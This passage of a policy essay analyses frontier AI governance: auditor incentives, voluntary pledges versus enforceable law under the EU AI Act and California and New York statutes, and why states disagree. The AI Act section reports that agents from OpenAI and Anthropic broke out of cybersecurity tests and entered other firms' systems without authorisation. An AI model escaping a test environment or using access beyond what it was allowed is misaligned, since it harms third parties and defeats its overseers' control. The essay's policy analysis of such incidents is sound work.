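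Companies still paid their own auditors after these reforms, and failures continued elsewhere under similar arrangements. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved the accounts for years, and for part of that time it relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard without asking the bank directly whether the money was there. An AI evaluator who reads only the logs a developer has selected is in the same position, even if she is honest and someone else pays her.

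The best evidence that auditors' pay arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

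A similar scheme for frontier AI would be cheap. At $500,000 a person, the 60 assessors would cost $30 million a year, or $5 million for each of the six companies. Developers would object that a randomly assigned evaluator might lack the right expertise or leak secrets, which is reasonable in a field with so few qualified people. A regulator could address these concerns by drawing from a short list of approved organisations for each type of risk, and by letting the developer reject one name but not choose the replacement.

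Re-measurement would be harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second inspector could put another probe in the same chimney. To allow a repeat test, an AI developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model, its tools and the records of the first test, and give the second evaluator the same access as the first. Financial auditors also work to detailed accounting rules, so an inspector can show that an auditor got something wrong, whereas two honest AI evaluators could disagree about whether the same safety case was good enough.

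## Voluntary pledges and legal duties

Suppose that a week before launch, independent evaluators find that a new model can break into hospital networks despite its safeguards. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French analysis of the Paris Call, asks who could make the developer postpone the launch. The answer depends on what the developer has promised and which laws apply to it.

### From declaration to treaty

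A political declaration does not bind companies, so the developer in this example could launch its model even if every government had declared that dangerous models should stay off the market.

A developer that signed the Seoul commitments would break its pledge if it launched a model whose remaining risk it judged intolerable. It might lose customers or staff, but it would probably not be taken to court. The United States is a partial exception, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so over broken privacy promises.

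A code of practice describes good conduct in more detail and may be linked to a law. Companies join the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by emailing a form to the AI Office, according to the European Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code as a guide to showing compliance with the AI Act, but not as conclusive evidence of it. The Commission could not fine a signatory just for ignoring the Code. It would have to show that the company had breached a duty under the Act.

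A statute binds every company within its scope, including those that objected to it. A treaty usually affects a developer only through the laws of the states that ratify it. In the hospital example, a statute in the developer's main market would therefore be more useful than a treaty that no state had yet turned into domestic law.

### What gives a promise force

Precise wording matters as much in commitments about testing as in commitments about disclosure. If a developer promises an outside evaluator 20 working days with the model before release, anyone who knows the dates can check whether it kept the promise.

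Someone also has to check whether companies meet the deadlines in their pledges. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the organisers of the 2025 Paris summit left follow-up of the companies' Seoul promises out of the programme, so journalists and non-profit groups did the checking, using what the companies had chosen to publish.

Finally, breaking the promise has to cost more than keeping it. If a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a promised test and launching three weeks early, a $600 million fine would deter it only if it expected at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain, unless the company also feared the publicity. Private contracts can also make breaking a promise expensive. A bank could sue for breach if its purchase agreement required the 20-day test, but a hospital attacked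 using someone else's copy of the model could not rely on that contract.

### The developer clauses of the Paris Call

The table lists the clauses addressed to developers in the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. For each clause, it shows what conduct would clearly break the promise and what wording leaves the decision to the company.

| Clause | What would show a breach | What leaves the choice to the developer |
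|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and "known risks" | Total silence about a model, or internal records of a known risk that the developer never disclosed | How much to disclose, when and to whom |
| Support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators" | Very little, perhaps presenting a subsidiary as independent | "where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
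| Implement "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Engineers try to stop a model on the company's own servers and have no means of doing so | "within their control"; the examples include "restrictions", so a partial limit might count |
| Acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards | Nothing | The clause contains no action to take |
| Recognise the importance of risk management, real-time monitoring, red-teaming and protected reporting lines | Nothing | "Recognize the importance" comes before the word "must" and weakens it |
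| Work on a governance structure with "independent oversight" | Doing no work on it at all | "working on", with no date for finishing |

The disclosure and shutdown promises are the firmest, because neither contains the word "appropriate" and an incident could reveal a breach of either. For example, if an agent attacked another company for six hours while engineers searched for a way to stop it, the developer would find it hard to argue that it had a working shutdown mechanism.

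The evaluation clause is by far the weakest of those that require action. Its provisos let the developer judge what is appropriate and proportionate, and its phrase about existing practices can be read two ways. The phrase could set a minimum, so that OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September, could not offer less. Or it could set a maximum, so that a developer that has never admitted outsiders could keep refusing them. A company accused of breaking the clause would naturally argue for the second reading.

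The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has similar wording. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers deal with incidents and misuse after deployment "where appropriate". Such phrases are reasonable because not every measure suits every developer. Synthesia, for example, has little need to pay biologists to test whether its video generator can help design a virus. The same exception could work without letting the company decide when it applies. For example, a developer could be required to arrange an outside evaluation unless its national authority agreed in writing that none was needed.

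Developers also share some promises with the governments that signed. All signatories commit to strict compliance with recognised safety standards, "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This commitment has no "where appropriate" qualifier, so a strict reader could conclude that every developer covered by a recognised standard owes an outside evaluation, whatever the later clause allows. In legal documents, however, a specific clause usually prevails over a general one that conflicts with it, which would favour the developer.

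Once a standard format exists, it would be easy to check whether developers have kept their promise to publish evaluation findings. Until then, a developer can give the lack of a format as its reason for not publishing.

### Lack of teeth, and the case for broad wording

CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, is an independent French think tank working to prevent major risks from AI. After the New Delhi summit, whose declaration grouped its aims under seven "chakras", CeSIA titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). Stanciuc reported that CeSIA criticised the Paris Call on similar grounds, saying that the text has no means of enforcement and that the signatories have no shared limits on risk.

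The complaints about missing penalties and missing shared limits need different remedies. A penalty could be suspension from the list of signatories or a fine under national law. Shared limits would require every developer to stop at the same point, for example when a model could complete a given attack on a replica of a hospital network without human help. If penalties were introduced without shared limits, officials could only punish developers for missing their own targets. Shared limits would let the public see which developers had exceeded them, even if there were no penalties.

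The main defence of the broad wording is that it won signatures. This has some support, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their government did not. The list of states also grew quickly, but sources differ on how much. Technomedia, citing the Élysée's list on 10 November, counted twelve states, including Kenya but not Britain or Japan. The Dutch list of nine includes both Britain and Japan.

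After the 2025 Paris summit, Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the smallest common denominator often leads to "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

Earlier texts also suggest that vague wording was not the reason companies signed. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise, absent from the Paris Call, to hold back a dangerous model. The EU Code is longer and more demanding than either. Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies had a reason to accept its precise wording, because the AI Act applied to them anyway and the Code was the easiest way to show compliance.

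### Whether developers keep their pledges

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023, and the number of companies had reached sixteen a year later. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. In the best-known test of whether companies keep such promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

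The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Scores reflected only conduct that outsiders could see, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. But a public promise is of limited use if the public cannot tell whether the company has kept it. Disclosure on this point may have improved since then, because the 2025 transparency index found that eight of 13 companies described how they guard their weights. The comparison is loose, since the two studies covered different companies and used different criteria.

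The simplest check on the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a safety framework. Twenty companies eventually signed, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, counted twelve frameworks published by December 2025. It scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so criteria that no developer had met do not fully explain the low scores. Most companies had set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

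These figures measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them. Evidence about conduct comes mostly from individual cases. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not produce it until August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the March version experimental, replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The dispute could continue because the commitments do not define when a model counts as released.

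The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above D for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems. The grades depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, but the low scores agree with those from the other two studies.

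All these results date from before anyone could fine a developer under the new laws. California's law took effect in January 2026 and the Commission's power to fine began in August, so companies now have more reason to follow their frameworks. At least one prominent pledge has weakened in the meantime. Anthropic had promised never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient. According to CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, the company abandoned that promise in early 2026, while most observers were watching its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic might therefore get full marks in a study of compliance with its new policy while doing less than it once promised.

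### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, as well as provide the model documentation and the training-content summary. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and evaluate it, including by trying to attack it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

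The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. For intentional or negligent breaches, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change any fine.

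In the hospital example, the Commission could therefore make the developer postpone its launch in Europe, but someone would first have to tell officials what the evaluators found.

The Act also lets the Commission turn a pledge into a legal duty. If the Commission is concerned about a systemic risk and the developer offers to take specific measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A developer that offered to run monthly break-out tests on its evaluation environment would then be legally required to run them. The Commission must also take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine.

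Its first major test concerns the agents that escaped in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Yicai, which was relaying Chinese state television's account of American reporting. The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, and the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Officials were still assessing the companies' replies in early December, so neither company yet faced a formal case.

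*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. On the reading most favourable to the companies, this exclusion applies to a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model, even if the test goes badly wrong.

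There are at least two replies. The exclusion would not apply if the model in the test was already on sale. It also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which arguably describes an agent operating on the open internet, inside another company's servers. The companies could answer that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody planned the escape. That reading is defensible, but oddly, it would give a developer fewer duties after losing control of a test than after planning one properly.

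The dates cause another difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. Officials may find it easier to act on what the companies did afterwards, such as how completely they reported the incidents and whether they fixed their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic would also find it awkward to argue that testing was outside the AI Office's remit, because both signed the EU Code, under which signatories assess risk throughout a model's development.

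Staffing may determine how many such cases the Commission can handle. A submission published by artificialintelligenceact.eu praises the technical staff the AI Office has hired but calls for its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

### California and New York

The state laws have a narrower scope than the AI Act, as the table shows, and much smaller fines.

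| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same developers as in California |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
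| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while the largest Californian fine for a single violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. The New York legislature's original 2025 text allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version contains neither provision, so New York officials will not be able to use that ban to stop the launch in the hospital example.

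SB 53's most useful feature is that it lets California enforce companies' own safety promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A promise to test a filter before every release, which was voluntary under the Seoul commitments, therefore becomes enforceable in California once the developer writes it into its framework.

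The developer can still change the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its earlier promise, but the company would have had to publish its reasons. Developers' lawyers may also write vaguer frameworks, because a specific promise now creates legal risk. SB 53 reduces this incentive by requiring some minimum contents, but it does not set the risk thresholds.

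Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties in California, and the penalty clause does not cover them. A start-up with one very capable model and few customers could fall into that group. Congress could replace both state laws with a federal one, which might be stricter or weaker.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. States outside Europe may join. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025.

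The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. By the end of 2025, that had not happened.

Even if it were in force, the convention would add little to the duties of a frontier developer. Each state must address risks from private companies, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national security, or research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A conference of the parties would discuss how states were carrying out the convention, but there would be no court to rule on breaches and no fines. A binding treaty can therefore contain the same qualifiers that weaken the Paris Call, and these let governments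 choose how to address the risks from companies.

### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Recent laws are good evidence that voluntary pledges can prepare the way for legal duties. Developers had been writing safety frameworks since 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice. The EU Code and SB 53 then required something companies already knew how to produce. This made the cost of compliance easy to estimate, and companies could not easily claim that compliance was impossible. Pledges also let governments learn which wording works before they attach penalties to it.

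The opposing argument is that a pledge reduces the pressure to legislate. A government can announce success the day a pledge is signed, and companies can point to their promises when legislators propose a bill. A 2025 commentary in the Deccan Herald warned against repeating the experience with cars, where thousands died before seat belts became mandatory in the 1960s.

The chemical industry provides better evidence. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers adopted a set of safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared pollution from members' plants with pollution from other companies' plants and found that members were improving more slowly. At the time, the trade association did not require outside checks and had not expelled anyone for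 failing to comply. The result may not carry over to AI, where far fewer companies are involved and the public watches them more closely, but it shows that companies can join a scheme that has no checks or penalties and still improve more slowly than companies outside it.

King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. After two months of negotiation, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, had drafted them. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control, but it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

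It would be very hard to show that a company had broken such a promise. Google signed these principles after staying out of the Paris Call a month earlier. This is some evidence that vaguer wording attracts signatures, but the vagueness is also a reason to give those signatures less weight.

The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities has become more precise since President Trump called it "morally binding" in September. LaCasse reports that the government's AI task force and the developers have agreed on deadlines. The companies must have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. In January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six signatories to name its evaluator, which nobody can yet do under the Paris Call. The consequences of missing a deadline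 are unknown. A developer could also meet the evaluator requirement by signing a contract with an evaluator but giving it almost no access.

Whether the pact leads to a law depends on the next Congress, which the Democrats will control from January. Legislators could keep its structure and add criteria, publication and penalties. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, recommends roughly this course in a Council on Foreign Relations article on trust. He welcomes voluntary commitments as a start but wants Congress to authorise a body with power to set and enforce rules. Bill Gates has asked Congress for a standalone regulator, according to LaCasse. Opponents of a law could use the pact to argue that a statute is unnecessary, especially if the companies meet both deadlines.

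Britain is the clearest case of delay. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, Parliament has passed no such law, and Andy Burnham now wants international agreement first. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that Burnham has committed to pushing for major safeguards ahead of the Manchester summit in November 2027, but says the timetable could shift dramatically.

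Seeking agreement first has advantages. A developer might delay or withhold its products in Britain if British rules were much stricter than others, and a rule that applied only to the British market would do little about models used elsewhere. A prime minister who has not yet set his own country's rules may also find it easier to mediate between Washington and Beijing.

The wait could be harmful, and the G20 might agree on nothing. If leaders did agree on a compact in Manchester and Parliament then took a year to turn it into law, the duties would begin in late 2028. The AI Security Institute's November letter described the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete as doubling every five months. At that pace, models would by then be completing cyber tasks nearly 30 times as long as today's.

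Britain could start with a short statute that gives the institute access to frontier models before release and requires developers to report serious incidents to it. Neither duty depends on an international standard, and both already have partial counterparts in the EU, so the largest developers would have little reason to leave the British market over them. Ministers could leave risk thresholds, which are harder for one country to set alone, to the negotiations for Manchester.

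## Why states disagree

The negotiators preparing the Manchester summit will have to settle who should make rules for AI, whom the rules should serve, and how strict they should be.

### What each side argues

The American case begins with the benefits of AI. In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He was addressing Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. He argued that a country's sovereignty depends on its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, so governments should give companies and researchers room to work. At the Security Council in September, Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain AI with a "new global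 governance structure", and he offered allies a share of the benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

American officials also fear losing ground to China. In November, Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a rule that slowed American developers would also make America's allies less safe. The administration also distrusts international forums. In its AI Action Plan, quoted in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (September 2025) by the American think tank CSIS, it complained of "burdensome regulations" and growing Chinese influence in such bodies. One worry behind this is that a common rule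 might bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, because American companies face independent courts and a free press.

The administration accepts some testing. In June, Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order rules out mandatory licensing and does not specify what officials should look for in those 30 days.

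China argues that every country should help write the rules, which makes the United Nations the natural place to do it. CSIS reports that at the UN in 2025, Chinese representatives warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations" and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to American export controls. China also promotes open-weight models and tells other countries that they should not have to take sides. This appeals to governments that worry about being cut off. If a health ministry in Senegal downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, no foreign government can switch it off, whereas access to a model on an American company's servers depends on the company and on Washington. Kerry, a former American official now at Brookings, argued in July that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models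 had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

China's position also serves its interests. CSIS argues that decisions by consensus at the UN would dilute American influence and win China goodwill. That is probably true, but the argument for including everyone could still be right. China's support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with its calls for human control, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. China has also proposed an institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

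The European Union can act without a global agreement because developers must follow its law to sell in its market. In Geneva in July, a senior Commission official, Roberto Viola, warned against a race to the bottom and called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Companies could use weak global rules to argue that the EU should loosen its own. But the EU feels competitive pressure too. Tanner and colleagues note that it has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, by 16 months. The delay does not apply to the duties of frontier developers.

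Britain's case for acting as a broker rests partly on the developers' warnings. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the heads of the AI companies were admitting that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He wants to use the G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Britain has a respected testing institute and close ties with Washington, and it got both the United States and China to sign a safety text at Bletchley. Those ties may count against it in Beijing, and since November it has also been a party to a text that neither power signed.

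India and many developing countries put access first. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The case for putting access first is clearest in a country with too few doctors, where people die if a useful medical model arrives a year late. Some 2.2 billion people are still offline. The UN's scientific panel attributes the gap between countries to unequal access to models, skills and infrastructure, and to unequal power to influence how AI develops. Developing countries do not all have the same priorities, however, and Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call.

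Finland, Norway and their co-signatories want to explore an international institution because most of them have no frontier developers to regulate. When an American company's agent enters an Australian database, Australia bears the risk but has little say over how the company tests its agents. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that no country can contain such risks alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised, before the accidents of the summer, to make their models more secure, and that it would be naive to assume outsiders know of every incident.

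An institution without the United States and China would have few frontier developers to oversee, but it could still pool the testing staff of smaller countries and set standards for their markets. The UN has few near-term opportunities to create such a body. António Guterres, the secretary-general, has asked countries to agree within a year on an inclusive framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). But the Global Dialogue's next session, in May 2027, will be its last under its present mandate.

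### Does restraint mean losing the race?

Trump often argues that rules would hold the United States back in its race with China. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he said at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because someone who opposes "globalist" rules could still accept strict American ones.

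The objection assumes three things: that meeting the requirements takes time, that the rival will not accept them too, and that falling behind would do more harm than the requirements prevent. An example with invented numbers shows how much the objection depends on the third assumption.

States A and B must each decide whether to race or to restrain their developers by holding models back until test results are satisfactory. A state gains 2 points by taking the lead and loses 6 by falling behind. The loss is larger because governments usually fear a rival's military advantage more than they value their own. Each state that races also creates a risk of an accident that would harm both. The table shows A's result for three estimates of how many points each state loses from that risk. B's results are the same with the letters swapped.

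| | Accident risk costs 1 | Accident risk costs 4 | Accident risk costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B restrains | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| A restrains, B races | −7 | −10 | −14 |
| Both race | −2 | −8 | −16 |

If the harm from the risk is set at 1, the two states face the same problem as competing developers. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of −2 instead of the 0 they would get from mutual restraint, and neither would keep a promise to hold back.

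At an accident cost of 4, A no longer gains by cheating. If B restrains, A gets 0 by restraining and −2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But if B races, A gets −8 by racing and −10 by restraining, so mutual racing is stable too. The outcome therefore depends on what each side believes about the other. A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 75% at an accident cost of 3 and falls to 25% at a cost of 5.

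If the harm from an accident is set at 8, each state fears an accident more than losing the race. Each should then hold back even if the other races and there is no treaty.

Repeating the choice can also make restraint stable when the accident risk is small. If A and B faced it every year, a state that cheated would gain 1 point in the first year and then lose 2 points in each later year of racing. This works only if the other side notices the cheating quickly and both expect more rounds. A government that believes the first country to build self-improving AI will win for good has little reason to think about later rounds.

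American officials have mostly talked as if the accident risk were small. Kratsios told the UN in 2025 that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that its "bad elements" needed very careful management. Bessent's argument about Chinese cyberattacks makes falling behind look more dangerous, so restraint is harder to sustain at any given level of accident risk. Chinese leaders talk more often about losing control, but speeches don't bind them, and a state that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the state ahead to slow down.

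The best reply to Trump's objection is that many requirements would cause very little delay. A duty to report incidents would not delay any release. If American developers had a six-month lead and every model had to wait 30 days for tests, they would lose at most a sixth of that lead, even if Chinese developers did not wait at all. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. With about five times as much computing power as China, the United States can accept some delay.

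The objection is much stronger against a rule that holds back any model whose developer cannot show it is safe. With current techniques, the delay could last for years. No government that fears falling behind a rival would accept such a rule without good evidence that the rival was following it too.

The two-state example also leaves out other countries. Britain, France and India could each build or host frontier models if the two leading states slowed down. An accident could harm countries that had no part in the race, so they have reason to want restraint even if the United States and China would both rather take the risk.

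### Who pays for the requirements, and who writes them

If outside evaluations, documentation and security cost a frontier developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up in Bengaluru with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The start-up might stop developing its own frontier models and build on an American one. On this view, a safety requirement protects the companies already ahead, most of which are American, and the countries where they pay taxes.

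The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as California does in part. This does not work very well for the most severe risks, because a model that can plan an attack on a power grid is just as dangerous if its developer is small. Public funding would deal with the problem more directly. A government could pay for small developers' evaluations with a levy on the largest developers, so that start-ups could meet the same standard at little cost.

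The complaint about rich countries is more about influence than money. Countries with testing institutes and frontier developers have the staff to write technical standards, while other countries receive the finished text. CSIS found that many governments at the launch of the UN dialogue emphasised sovereignty and wanted states to have a say over the scientific panel, while Western states tended to prefer independent experts. An official from a country that has never built a frontier model could reasonably object to her country's hospitals having to choose models based on a test written in California.

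Yet a world without common requirements would also be unfair to poorer countries. Their citizens would use the same models with less protection, because a government without an AI safety institute cannot test a model, and one with a small market has little power over the developer. Attackers with AI tools can also reach a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in London, and the Nairobi hospital may have fewer people to defend it. The fairness objection is a good reason to change who drafts the standards and who pays for the tests, but a much weaker reason to have no standards.

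The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a precedent for offering states access to technology in return for accepting controls. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers undertook to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Almost every state joined, but many have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. A similar agreement on AI might offer developing countries computing power, training and early access to defensive tools in return for supporting common tests. Given the complaints about the nuclear treaty, those countries would be wise to ask for delivery dates.

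The United States already offers access through diplomacy, on different terms. At the Pax Silica meeting in June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity that favoured growth. Germany and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at that meeting and signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call three months later. Evidently neither government thought it had to choose between American supply chains and international control of frontier models.

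### Sovereignty and military secrets

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus, which in practice would give Russia a veto over common rules.

Sovereignty is a better argument against an international authority than against a common standard. States have shared technical standards for civil aviation since the 1940s. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts the standards, national authorities apply them, and a state that cannot comply must notify the others of the difference. Governments could similarly adopt a common test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Each government's own institute would run the test,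 and the United States would not have to let foreign officials into any company's offices.

Military secrecy is a more stubborn problem because armies and businesses use the same models, and any test of a model's civilian hacking ability also tests its military hacking ability. Suppose an international team tests whether a frontier model can break into computer networks, and the model finds a new way into a widely used router. The team has then learned of a flaw that an intelligence agency may already be exploiting. The agency would want the result kept secret, but the developer's customers would need to know about the flaw to fix it.

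States have so far avoided disagreement over military AI by leaving it out. The General Assembly excluded it from the UN dialogue on AI, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence. Excluding military AI makes a text easier to agree on, but it can create a large gap. A developer that trained a model under a defence contract could avoid the common tests, even if it later sold a version to companies.

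A rule could narrow the gap by covering any model that a developer sells or uses commercially, even if an army also uses it, while exempting purely military models. Governments might still resist, since rules on developers can limit how governments use their products. Tanner and colleagues report that a memorandum Trump signed in June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their systems. His administration is therefore unlikely to accept such limits from a committee in Geneva.

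### What counts as safe

Governments can all support "AI safety" while worrying about different things. A Chinese company that offered a chatbot that accurately describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would break rules requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values", while the same chatbot would cause no concern in France. Software that marks down women when ranking job applicants would be a safety problem for the EU, whose AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk. The US administration has dismissed much of the work on social equity as ideology, and officials there who discuss AI risk mostly mean cyberattacks and threats to national security. A minister whose country has few computers may worry most that it will never get the technology.

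Some diplomats conclude that a common standard would either be empty or impose one state's values on the rest. This is a serious objection to a general standard for "safe AI", and one reason summit texts so often use broad words. It has less force against a standard limited to a short list of specific dangers. No government wants a model to help a terrorist grow a pathogen, and a model that copies itself onto other people's servers is a problem for communist and liberal governments alike.

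Amodei recommended this approach to the Security Council. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Participants in a Brookings meeting in July saw views on risk converging, partly because the two main scientific reports cover many of the same subjects. The participants were mostly specialists, so governments may be further apart than the meeting suggested.

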